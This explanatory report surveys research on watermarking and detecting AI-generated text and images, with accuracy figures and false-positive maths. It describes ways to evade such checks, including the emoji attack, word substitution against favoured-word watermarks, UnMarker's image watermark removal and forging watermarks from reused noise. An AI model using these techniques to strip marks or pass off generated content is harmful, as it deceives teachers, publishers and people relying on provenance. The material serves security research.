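# Watermarking and Detection of AI-Generated Content in IEEE Security and Privacy Papers

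## How watermarks, detectors and signed records identify AI content

AI-generated text, images, audio and video are increasingly hard for people to tell from human work. Teachers want to know who wrote an essay, newspapers want to know whether a photograph is real, and AI companies want to keep machine-made text out of the training data for new models. Since 2021, researchers have presented papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on whether anyone can reliably tell that a text or image came from a machine when someone may be trying to hide it.

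IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has held the Symposium every year since 1980, and it is among the leading conferences in computer security. People in that field judge a method by how well it works against an adversary, someone who wants it to fail and may know how it works. A student handing in a chatbot's essay has a motive to reword it first, as does a fraudster to strip the watermark from a faked photograph, so high accuracy on unaltered samples is weak evidence that a method will work against such people.

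### What each method needs from the AI provider

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself that someone with the right key or software can later detect. The provider has to add the signal during generation, then either run a detector or give others the means to run one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes this as a collaboration between the provider and whoever runs the detector. It fails without that cooperation, because a person who runs a model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, as can a company that sees no reason to add one.

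Unmarked detection judges content by its own features and needs nothing from the provider. The detector either measures statistical patterns typical of machine output or uses a classifier trained on human and machine examples. AI developers train their models to imitate human work, so every improvement in the models removes some of the evidence. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) add in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey that the Symposium published in 2025, that nobody can guarantee such a detector's error rate in advance. Developers can only measure it on limited samples, and the reported rates are typically above one in a thousand.

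A signed record stores evidence of a file's origin in its metadata rather than in the content itself. The provider, or the maker of a camera or editing program, attaches information about how the file was made and signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check whether someone has altered that information. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of media and technology companies. A valid signature gives much firmer assurance than a statistical test. But as Susser and colleagues point out, a user can delete the metadata before posting the file. A missing record is therefore grounds for suspicion only if nearly all files from honest users carry one, which would require cameras, editing programs and platforms everywhere to attach and preserve records.

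Editing a document should invalidate its digital signature, but a watermark on AI output should remain detectable after editing.

A simpler approach is for the provider to keep a copy of everything its model produces and look up suspicious text in that archive. Zhao and colleagues argue that the archive would need a great deal of storage and cooperation between companies, could expose private conversations, and could not cover models that people download and run themselves.

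### What a watermark has to achieve

Most disputes about watermarks are about what it means for a watermark to work, and the survey by Zhao and colleagues is useful mainly because it defines this precisely.

A watermark should not make the model's output worse, and the survey ranks versions of this quality requirement by strictness. The weakest mathematical version limits *distortion*. Distortion is half the sum of the absolute differences between each possible response's probability with and without the watermark, measured on the prompt where that sum is largest. A *distortion-free* watermark reduces this to zero, or to a difference no efficient program could detect, for any single response. Problems can still appear across many responses. For example, an image model could produce only excellent pictures of dogs, and each picture would look fine on its own.

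The strictest grade, *undetectability*, closes that gap. Someone without the key cannot feasibly tell whether the watermark is on, even after querying the model as many times as they like and choosing each query based on earlier answers. The watermark also cannot lower quality in a way that any practical test could measure, because such a test would reveal the watermark.

Two rates measure a detector's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of marked or machine-made content that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked or human-made content that it flags. For watermarks, Zhao and colleagues require that, for *any* fixed piece of content, the probability that a randomly chosen key leads the detector to flag it stay below a set limit. Limiting the average over typical essays would not be enough, because a detector with a low average could still make most of its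 false accusations against one kind of writer.

*Robustness* is how much someone can edit or attack content before the detector can no longer find the watermark. A robustness claim must specify the kind of editing, because a watermark may survive a few swapped synonyms but not a full paraphrase. No useful watermark survives every edit. If an editor replaces the text with something unrelated, a detector that still found the watermark would be giving a false positive. Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who can submit texts to the detector repeatedly may keep adjusting a passage until it is no longer flagged. In *WRATH*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues exploit a further weakness in image watermarks. When a watermark survives resizing and compression, its survival can reveal which features of the picture carry it.

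The last requirement is that a watermark resist forgery, meaning attempts to place a provider's watermark on content that the provider's model did not make. Under the survey's formal definition, even an attacker who can query the marked model freely and holds the key for checking attribution cannot feasibly produce anything that passes the check, except exact copies of the model's outputs.

This definition conflicts with robustness. If someone inserts a "not" into a model's harmless paragraph and turns it into dangerous medical advice, a robust detector will still find the watermark, and the provider will appear to have written the advice. Zhao and colleagues resolve the conflict by using two checks on the same marked text. The tolerant check tests whether the text probably came from the model, and the exact check tests whether the model wrote precisely these words. A school might reasonably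 use the tolerant check to start a conversation with a student, but a court would need the exact check to blame a company for a sentence.

### A text watermark step by step

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known text watermark, the green-red watermark, in 2023. Its mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one ("word" will do here). At each step the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random according to them. The watermark acts between the scoring and the drawing:

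1. The software feeds a secret key and the last few words into a pseudorandom function. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same result.
2. That result splits the vocabulary into a favoured part (green) and the rest (red).
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, written δ, to the score of every favoured word.
4. The model draws its word as usual. For the next word the preceding words have changed, so the software makes a new split.

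If two words are equally likely and only one is on the favoured side, δ = 2 raises the favoured word's probability from 50% to 88%. A reader does not notice, because either word fits.

The detector needs the key, but it needs neither the prompt nor the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts the favoured words. A human writer who knows nothing of the key will land on the favoured side about as often as chance dictates, so the question is how far the count exceeds chance. If T is the number of words, G the number of favoured words among them and γ (gamma) the favoured share of the vocabulary, the detector computes

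z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The top line is the surplus of favoured words. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

If a watermark favours half the vocabulary at each step, a 200-word text written without it should contain about 100 favoured words by chance. If the detector finds 130, the score is z = (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.24. By the usual normal approximation, about one human text in 90,000 would score that high by chance. If someone then edits the text and the count falls to 110, the score drops to 1.41. About one human text in 13 would score that high, so the detector misses the watermark.

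When each split depends on the word before, replacing a word also scrambles the split for the next one. An editor who replaces words at random without knowing the key then has to change about 42% of them to bring the expected count down to 110. Some versions of the scheme use a single split for the whole text, which raises the figure to about 67%. However, a single split also lets an attacker look for the favoured words by counting which words appear unusually often in the marked model's output. An editor who knows that split needs only 20 well-chosen substitutions to bring the count down to 110.

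Other attacks take less effort. In what Zhao and colleagues call the emoji attack, the user asks the model to put an emoji between every two words, then deletes the emojis. The words stay the same, but their neighbours change, so the detector recreates the wrong splits.

Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold for z. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more marked ones. Suppose marked texts of 200 words contain 130 favoured words on average. With a threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about 30 human texts in a million, but it catches only about 59% of the marked ones, because many fall slightly short of the average. With a threshold of 2.33, it catches about 98% but wrongly flags roughly 10,000 human texts in a million. A company filtering training data might accept the second setting, but a university checking students' work should not. A true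 positive rate is therefore of little use without its false positive rate.

### Why short or predictable text carries a weaker mark

If the share of favoured words stays at 65%, as in the example, z grows with the square root of the text's length, from 2.12 at 50 words to 4.24 at 200 and 8.49 at 800. A short reply or social media post may therefore be watermarked correctly but contain too few words for reliable detection.

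Predictability weakens the watermark earlier, when the model is choosing words. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 99% and another word the remaining 1%, and only the other word is on the favoured side. A bonus of 2 raises that word's probability to only about 7%, so the model nearly always writes "Paris" and the detector gains no evidence. Raising the bonus to 4.6 would make the two words equally likely, but the model would then give the wrong answer half the time.

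The technical term for this freedom of choice is entropy. Susser and colleagues give computer code as an example of low-entropy text, and the same system with the same watermark will usually mark a program more weakly than a short story. No design avoids this limit entirely. If a prompt permits only one correct response, the system can add a watermark only by making the response incorrect. Zhao and colleagues explain that this is why mathematical guarantees of detection usually apply only to text that is random enough. Images, audio and video normally have enough entropy to hold a longer message, such as the model version or a user identifier, while practical text watermarks hold a few bits at most.

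### The main Symposium papers

The earliest of the main papers is from 2021, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites it. More of the main papers come from 2025 than from any other year. The proceedings from IEEE (2025) included three papers on watermarking and three on proving that an edited photograph or video is authentic. The three on authenticity address a weakness of signed records, since even a harmless crop invalidates an ordinary signature on the original picture.

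IEEE's *Accepted Artifacts* page for the May 2026 meeting lists no papers on watermarking or on detecting AI-generated content. The page covers only papers with released code or data, so the full programme may include some. The years below are those of the meetings, although IEEE posts accepted papers online beforehand and many authors post their own versions even earlier.

- **2021:** *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, by Abdelnabi and Fritz, trains a neural network to hide a message in text through small changes of wording.
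- **2023:** *Deepfake Text Detection*, by Pu and colleagues, tests unmarked detection on machine-written text collected from the web.
- **2024:** *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, by Frank and colleagues, surveys people in the United States, Germany and China.
- **2025:** *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, by Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, gives proofs about text watermarks that can identify individual users.
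- **2025:** *UnMarker*, by Kassis and Hengartner, attacks image watermarks, with success more than half the time according to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*.
- **2025:** *SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content*, by Zhao and 13 co-authors, is the survey behind the definitions above.
- **2025:** *VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, proves which edits separate a published photograph from its signed original.
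- **2025:** *Trust Nobody*, by Della Monica and colleagues, produces privacy-preserving proofs for edited photographs on a laptop.
- **2025:** *Eva*, by Zhang and colleagues, offers proofs of authenticity for compressed video.

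## Experiments and proofs on watermarks

### Rewriting a finished text to carry a message

*Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2020) hid a message in a finished text by changing a few of its words. The Symposium published the paper in 2021, when OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-3.

Abdelnabi and Fritz's system consists of three neural networks trained together. The first takes a passage and a string of bits (ones and zeros) and produces a lightly reworded passage. The second recovers the bits from the reworded passage alone. The third is trained to distinguish reworded passages from originals, and training penalises the first network whenever the third succeeds. These goals conflict because copying the passage exactly would hide no bits, while inserting rare words would make the bits easy to decode but the changes easy to spot. When Abdelnabi and Fritz left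 out the third network, the system kept replacing "the" with unlikely words such as "Milton", and a simple classifier could pick out the watermarked text almost perfectly.

They trained and tested the full system on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million words for training, and hid 4 bits in each passage of about 80 words. The second network recovered 97% of the bits, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the changes swapped small words, such as changing "at the ruins" to "on the ruins". Others broke the grammar ("He is could present"). Generating 20 versions of each passage and keeping the most natural one improved the writing but lowered accuracy to about 86%. Six judges gave sentences from this setting an average of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.65 for the originals.

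Four bits allow only 16 messages, so an unmarked passage will match a given message by chance one time in 16. Reliable detection therefore takes several passages. Ten passages, or 800 words, carry 40 bits. At 86% accuracy, the decoder gets about 34 of those bits right, and about one unmarked text in 240,000 would match at least that many by chance. For this reason, Abdelnabi and Fritz aimed the method at whole news articles and considered it unsuitable for short posts.

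They tried four kinds of attack:

- **Random edits.** Deleting between 5% and 20% of the words, or replacing them with synonyms, lowered accuracy by at most 6.5% and did much more damage to the meaning.
- **Denoising.** A network trained to repair corrupted text lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.
- **Adding a second watermark.** An attacker who trained a copy of the system on the same data, and used it to watermark the text again, lowered accuracy by about 13 points.
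- **Reversing the watermark.** A network trained on that copy's output to undo its changes lowered accuracy by about 12 points and altered the text far less.

With the original system instead of a copy, the last two attacks brought accuracy close to chance.

An experiment like this measures resistance only to attacks the researchers thought of and could build at the time. None of the four attacks resembles asking a capable chatbot to paraphrase an article, which anyone can do today. The test passages were also written by humans, so the results don't show how much the method would harm a chatbot's prose.

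Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried hiding the message while a language model was writing. Accuracy fell when the model had to compose its own text, so they preferred to watermark finished text, which works with any model. Later systems, including the favoured-word method, watermark during generation. Watermarking finished text means replacing words that the writer chose, often with slightly worse ones, whereas watermarking during generation can favour one of several words to which the model gives about equal probability. These later systems also use a secret key instead of a trained decoder, which makes it possible to calculate the false positive rate and to prove properties of the watermark that experiments could only provide evidence for.

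### Proving which user a text came from

Earlier proofs about text watermarks covered only one answer to one prompt. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) object that nobody uses a chatbot that way, and show that such a guarantee can fail at the second prompt. Their example is a watermarked model that leaves out the watermark whenever the prompt already contains it. A prompt written without seeing the model's output almost never contains the watermark, so the old guarantee still holds. But a user who pastes the first answer into the second prompt gets unmarked text.

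Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn suggested this example after finding an error in an earlier version of the paper, which claimed that, for certain watermarks, robustness to a single prompt implies robustness to many. The corrected paper proves the narrower result that one particular watermark, which Christ, Gunn and Or Zamir published in 2023, survives repeated prompting.

Cohen and colleagues use that watermark, which gives only a yes or a no, to build one that identifies the user. It is meant for cases such as a chatbot that runs romance scams. The victims will not check messages for watermarks, but the police may later have the messages and want to know whose account produced them.

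The paper's method gives each user a number written in binary. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time, and 28 bits are enough to number them all. The provider holds two keys for each bit position, one for 0 and one for 1, so 56 in total. As the model writes, the software divides the answer into blocks. For each block, it picks a bit position at random and applies the key that matches the user's bit. To trace a text, the provider tests it against all 56 keys and recovers the user's number. The more obvious method, giving every user a separate key, would require testing the text against every user's key.

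Several users might mix their outputs to avoid being traced. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace the plain number with a longer string of bits from a fingerprinting code, a tool that can trace leaked preview copies of films. Colluders can only mix the bits they hold, so wherever all their strings have a 1, the mixture has a 1 too. As long as the group is no larger than a limit set in advance, the code uses this to identify at least one colluder without accusing an innocent user, except with negligible probability. The code cannot guarantee finding more than one, because the group could publish just one member's text.

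The guarantee covers any edited text that "approximates enough blocks" of the model's output:

- **A block** is a stretch of output random enough to carry the watermark. Predictable text contains few blocks or none.
- **Approximates** depends on the underlying watermark, which may tolerate some edits within a block or none.
- **Enough** means one block for detecting that a model wrote part of the text, but many more for tracing a user.

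Tracing needs more blocks because the software picks bit positions at random, so some positions repeat before others appear at all. With 28 bits, it takes about 110 blocks on average to cover every position, and about 480 to reduce the chance of missing any position to one in a million. Protecting against collusion requires still more blocks, and the number grows faster than the square of the number of colluders. The blocks can come from any of the user's conversations, in any order, with other writing in between.

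Unlike an experiment, a proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The assumptions here are demanding. The attacker must lack both the key and the computing power to break the underlying cryptography. For the one watermark that Cohen and colleagues prove suitable, "approximates" means an exact copy, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who changes a word in every block. They conjecture that two watermarks that tolerate more changes would also qualify.

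The watermark must also be undetectable, which the favoured-word method is not. A user who could tell which blocks share a key could keep only those blocks and so reveal only one bit of the number. If the watermark is detectable, the theorem applies only if the edited text contains nearly everything the model wrote for that user. Cohen and colleagues suspect that weaker conditions would be enough in practice.

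A successful trace also identifies only the account that generated the text. If one person publishes a chatbot's essay and a stranger copies it into a scam, the trace leads to the first person.

### An attack on seven image watermarks

Images have more room for a watermark than text does, but Kassis and Hengartner (2025) found in *UnMarker* that an attacker who knows very little can often remove it. Their attacker has a watermarked image and a rented computer with a powerful GPU, but does not know which watermark the image carries, cannot query the detector and has no data for training a model.

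UnMarker argues that a watermark that works in any picture and survives cropping and compression must lie in the overall balance of fine and coarse variation across the image, because individual pixel values vary too much from one picture to the next. Non-semantic watermarks, which leave a picture looking the same, rely on fine detail, while semantic watermarks, which alter its structure or content, rely on coarser variation. The attack disturbs both kinds of variation, within limits set by a measure of visual similarity, and trims the picture's edges.

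Kassis and Hengartner tested seven published watermarks on 100 images each. Before the attack, the detectors recognised every image. The table shows the share they still recognised afterwards. For comparison, it also includes an older attack that adds noise to an image and rebuilds it with a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. Here, the older attack is combined with the same trimming. Yu1 and Yu2 are the paper's labels for two watermarks from one research group.

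| Watermark | Kind | Detected after UnMarker | Detected after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | Non-semantic | 0% | 0% |
| Yu2 | Non-semantic | 0% | 3% |
| StableSignature | Non-semantic | 4% | 0% |
| PTW | Non-semantic | 11% | 16% |
| Yu1 | Non-semantic | 31% | 8% |
| Tree-Ring | Semantic | 40% | 79% |
| StegaStamp | Semantic | 43% | 95% |

UnMarker improves on the older attack mainly against the two semantic watermarks, which many researchers had considered the most promising. The older attack already worked about as well against the other five, and trimming alone defeated Yu2.

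UnMarker's pictures stayed close to the originals. On LPIPS, a similarity measure on which 0 means identical, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on the watermark, and Kassis and Hengartner take 0.15 as the point where changes become visible. The rebuilt pictures averaged between 0.17 and 0.33. On a second measure, which compares whole sets of images, neither attack was consistently better. UnMarker took up to five minutes per picture on a machine that rented for $32.77 an hour, which comes to less than $3 a picture.

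All seven watermarks were open-source. Kassis and Hengartner asked AI providers for access to their systems but got no reply, so the paper has no results for a commercial watermark. They tested each watermark on 100 images, so the 43% for StegaStamp has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Whether watermarks are a viable defence

Kassis and Hengartner conclude that watermarking "is not a viable defense against deepfakes". They count a watermark as defeated once its detector finds fewer than half of the watermarked images, because a coin flip would catch half of the fakes. But a coin flip would also flag half of all genuine photographs. At the threshold they chose, StegaStamp's detector should flag at most about 1% of genuine photographs, while still flagging about 43% of AI images altered by UnMarker.

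Errors on genuine images matter to a newspaper deciding whether a photograph is real, although Kassis and Hengartner consider them irrelevant to security. Even the weakened watermark gives the newspaper useful evidence when the detector finds it, but failing to find it is much less informative. An attacker who needs only one convincing fake can also make ten attempts for less than $30.

Zhao and colleagues call watermarking "not a silver bullet" but expect it to be useful, mainly because most people will never try to remove a watermark. For example, if a company wants to keep AI images out of its training data, most of the people who share such images lose nothing if the company recognises them. Cohen and colleagues add that even a little extra work can significantly hinder a bad actor.

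Much of this disagreement is about which users a watermark has to stop. The UnMarker results are good evidence that the tested watermarks would not reliably stop a determined forger, but the experiment did not cover people who post AI images without thinking about watermarks.

It is less clear whether better designs could stop the forger. Kassis and Hengartner think they could not, because a watermark strong enough to survive would have to change pictures too visibly. They support this with general reasoning and seven examples, but do not prove it. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes combining semantic and non-semantic watermarks in one image to resist UnMarker.

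Researchers have proved that adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it removes a non-semantic watermark if the noise is strong enough, although the result may no longer match the original closely. For text, Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that strong watermarking is impossible against motivated attackers with enough resources. Their own theorem is compatible with those proofs because its guarantee covers only texts that keep enough of the model's output.

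### Traces that removal leaves behind

An attacker who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as an ordinary photograph, but the removal may leave detectable traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of six recent attacks, with a separate detector for each. The detectors caught at least 99% of the altered pictures at a target false positive rate of 1%. In a further test of five attacks, only one of 750 pictures lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and also escaped detection.

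*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026), by contrast, reports no obvious, consistent artifacts after diffusion models remove a watermark, and calls detecting such removal an open problem. Both findings can be true, because a specialised detector may pick up statistical patterns that are not obvious.

The 99% figure applies when the investigator already has a detector for the attack used. *RemTraceNet* (2026) also relies on a specialist detector for each removal method, and its experiments do not test whether the detectors can tell malicious removal from every kind of harmless editing. A trace also cannot restore the watermark's message or show whose watermark it was. Attackers may also improve, as *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* proves, under idealised assumptions, that a watermark can be removed without leaving any trace.

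### Forged watermarks

A forger can add a company's watermark to a picture to blame the company for a harmful image or to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reject and Report* that one watermarked picture can be enough to do this. Many newer watermarks are hidden in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Someone with a similar generator can estimate that noise from a finished picture and reuse it for another. Making the watermark undetectable does not prevent this, because the forger can copy it without being able to read it.

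The exact check that Zhao and colleagues recommend for assigning blame would reject these forgeries, but it would also reject genuine AI pictures that a platform had compressed. Wang and colleagues' system, Tripwire-WM, instead ties the watermark to the picture's content by hiding a coded summary of that content in the same starting noise. If the detector finds the watermark but the summary does not match the picture, it reports a forgery to the company. Earlier defences mostly rejected forgeries as unmarked, so the company would not learn of the attempt.

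In one set of tests, the forger had the company's own image model. Tripwire-WM accepted none of the forgeries based on existing photographs and at most 1.8% of those with newly generated content. SemBind, the closest earlier defence, accepted up to 55.0% and 46.2%, respectively. Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine watermarked images at a false positive rate of one in a million.

This protection requires the company to generate each picture twice, because the summary has to come from a draft. It also assumes that forgers cannot query the detector and do not have the network that produces the summaries. Forgers could query the detector if the company opened it to the public, and there is no cryptographic guarantee that the network will stay secret.

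## Tests of detection without a watermark

Three Symposium studies tested how well software and people could recognise AI-generated content without a watermark, using AI systems that are now several years old.

### Text from commercial writing services

Researchers had mostly tested text detectors on samples they generated themselves. Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Text Detection*, instead collected text from tools the public was already using. Between November 2020 and April 2021, they gathered 1,000 articles from each of three commercial writing services, AI-Writer, ArticleForge and Kafkai. They added 887 comments by a GPT-3 bot that had talked with Reddit users for a week before anyone realised it was a bot. For each source, they found an equal number of human texts on similar subjects.

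Pu and colleagues tried six detectors on this material. Two are versions of GLTR, which uses a language model to predict each word of a text and counts how often the actual word is among the top predictions, because generators tend to produce likely words. The third, BERT-Defense, is a neural network trained on examples of human and machine writing. These three are meant for text on any subject. The other three, GROVER, RoBERTa-Defense and FAST, are meant for news, so they were tried only on the two news sources.

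The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Detector | Laboratory test | AI-Writer | ArticleForge | Kafkai | Reddit bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR-GPT2 | 98.5 | 1.6 | 44.1 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| BERT-Defense | 88.8 | 28.8 | 19.7 | 65.9 | 14.1 |
| GLTR-BERT | 79.6 | 64.8 | 85.6 | 41.4 | 83.4 |
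| GROVER | 87.1 | 87.6 | 76.9 | – | – |
| RoBERTa-Defense | 86.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | – | – |
| FAST | 87.0 | 94.9 | 88.5 | – | – |

GLTR-GPT2 had the best laboratory score but was almost useless on two of the four sources. The news detectors did much better, although they were tested only on news. Unfamiliar text seems to have been a large part of the problem. When the researchers gave BERT-Defense ten human-written and ten machine-written examples from ArticleForge, its score on that source rose from 19.7% to 85.3%.

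Pu and colleagues then tried to evade the detectors. Changing how the generator chose among likely words cut GLTR-GPT2's true positive rate by up to 98%, with no loss of writing quality on an automatic measure. FAST's rate fell by at most 10%. FAST tracks how a text refers to named people, places and things from sentence to sentence, which the generators of the time often got wrong. A simpler version that kept this feature was about as resilient as the full one, so the researchers attributed FAST's resilience to that feature. But an older attack that swaps words while repeatedly querying the detector got 99% of texts past FAST.

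### Images from customised generators

Some of the same researchers found a similar weakness in image detectors. Anyone can download and modify the image generator Stable Diffusion, and users had published more than 3,000 customised versions. In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a detector trained on images from one version would recognise images from the others.

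The researchers retrained eight published detectors to get the best performance from each. One works only on faces. The other seven had F1 scores between 86% and nearly 100% when the test pictures came from the same generator version as the training pictures. They then generated 1,000 pictures with each of 16 customised generator versions, chosen because they kept the content and quality of the originals.

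All seven detectors caught fewer fakes. Depending on the detector, the true positive rate fell by an average of 20% to 54% of its starting value. DCT, which looks for telltale patterns in an image's fine and coarse variation, had the smallest fall, from 89% to 71%. Pairing it with UnivCLIP, a detector built on a large general-purpose image model, raised the rate to 90%, but about one in six of the images the pair flagged was real.

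All eight detectors also performed worse under an attack that altered what a picture showed without adding noise. DCT, which had performed best against the customised generators, was among the weakest here, while UnivCLIP did far better. Retraining three of the detectors on attack images restored most of their accuracy. Abdullah and colleagues call this an immediate remedy but warn that attackers could adapt again.

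### How well people could tell

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. It excluded people who answered unusually fast or slowly, or gave every item the same rating, which left 2,609.

Each participant saw or heard one kind of media: recorded speech, photographs of faces, or news articles of about 100 words. Half of the 30 or so items were machine-made, and GPT-3 wrote the machine-made articles. Participants knew that the set contained both real and machine-made items but not the proportion, and rated each item from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

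| Medium | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Faces | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| News text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

The only result well above chance was for German speech, probably because the fakes were poorer. They sounded more robotic than those in the other languages. Age also made the clearest difference for German speech, where predicted accuracy fell from 69% in the youngest group to 51% in the oldest.

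Several personal traits affected detection, mostly by changing how suspicious people were. People with more trust in others recognised more of the human-made items and fewer of the machine-made ones. Those who did well on a short test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a gut answer, showed the opposite pattern. Familiarity with deepfakes helped people catch fake faces and articles but also made them doubt real ones, while for speech the effect was reversed. Because better accuracy on one kind of item usually came with worse accuracy on the other, none of these traits can be used to pick out reliable detectors.

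### When most texts are human

All three studies used roughly equal numbers of real and fake items. Classrooms and newsrooms rarely have such an even mix, which changes how much people should trust a detector's flag.

Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the machine-written essays and 45 of the 900 human-written ones, so about 32% of the 140 flagged essays were written by students.

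If only 1% of the essays were machine-written, about 16% of the flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that to about 91%, and to 99% in the original example. When AI use is rare, keeping the false positive rate low matters far more than catching the last few machine-written essays.

The same errors distort estimates of how common AI writing is. The school's detector flags 14% of essays when the true share is 10%, and would flag 5% if nobody had used AI. A researcher can correct the estimate by subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This works only if both rates are accurate. Here the correction gives (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10.

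A detector's own percentage cannot replace this calculation. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" might mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks AI-written.

### Text detectors on newer models

The 2026 Symposium included a paper on detecting AI-generated text without a watermark, although IEEE's artifacts page does not list it. In *AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative*, Layton, Medeiros, Butler and Traynor tested the five most popular commercial text detectors. They collected about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT existed and had language models write a version of each, according to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026).

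The five detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%. On 6,000 human papers, those rates would produce about three and more than 4,000 false accusations, respectively. The detectors missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the AI versions. Two detectors did well, but their reliability fell sharply when the researchers asked the language model for more complex vocabulary. The researchers concluded that such tools are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

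Accuracy also varied widely between detectors in other tests. Jabarian and Imas compared detectors on 1,992 passages, with AI text from four 2025 models. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that the commercial detector Pangram produced essentially no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. The open-source detector RoBERTa wrongly flagged 30% to 78% of human texts, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*. Chicago Booth notes that even the commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

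The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a simple prompt, the detectors missed at most 1% of the passages. When the same models imitated an author from five writing samples, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%. The detectors did worst on scientific writing, where each missed about a quarter or more of the imitations.

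General-purpose chatbots can now also detect AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models a single document and a fixed prompt, with no web access. On a collection of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, while Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. The test also shows how quickly chatbots have improved at detection, since GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled only 55% of the prose correctly in a smaller sample.

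Pu and colleagues' main finding therefore still holds for many detectors, but no longer for the best ones on ordinary AI text. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven research detectors on unfamiliar subjects and models, and found that they did poorly when false positives had to stay low. Deliberate evasion also still works against good commercial detectors. FAST's approach is probably less effective now, because it relied on factual errors that current models make much less often.

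### Edited text and non-native writers

Text that people and AI wrote together is harder to classify. In a sample of 860 documents, the leading closed models that Desai and colleagues tested recognised at least 95% of the fully AI-written texts, but only 77% to 81% of those where a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose. Part of the difficulty is deciding how to label such texts. The benchmarks label a human text as AI prose after even a light AI edit, which in one dataset typically changed 2% of the words, whereas Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after more editing.

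Writing style can mislead a detector even when no AI is involved. *Who Wrote This?* recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Those detectors are old, and the figure may not apply to current ones. But *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing and found that some of the problem remains. Although the author and content stayed the same, the scores changed by a practically significant amount in 7 of the 13 detectors. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, so depending on the detector, a non-native writer might get a higher score for unpolished English or for having it professionally edited.

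### Images and people in 2026

Machine Heart's *Ant AI Wins CVPR 2026 Challenge* reports that the winner of a 2026 contest in robust detection of AI images had a ROC AUC of 0.9723. ROC AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A newspaper would need to know the false positive rate at a particular threshold, which ROC AUC doesn't give.

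Competition winners are also not typical. *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Quebec research institute Mila, says that modern generators have surpassed most deepfake detectors. One cause is old training and test data. *OpenFake* (2025) criticises earlier datasets for concentrating on portraits of single faces when political fakes often show crowds, protests, disasters or invented screenshots. It offers newer images and lets the public keep adding fakes that fool a live detector. Abdullah and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar generators still looks sound.

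People have not clearly become better at detecting fake images. Mila reports that they detect only about half of those from modern models. Americans in Frank and colleagues' survey rated 78% of the fake faces as human, so half may be an improvement, or people may have become more suspicious of every picture. Without knowing how often they reject real photographs, nobody can say whether they do better than guessing.

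### What surveys and field samples add

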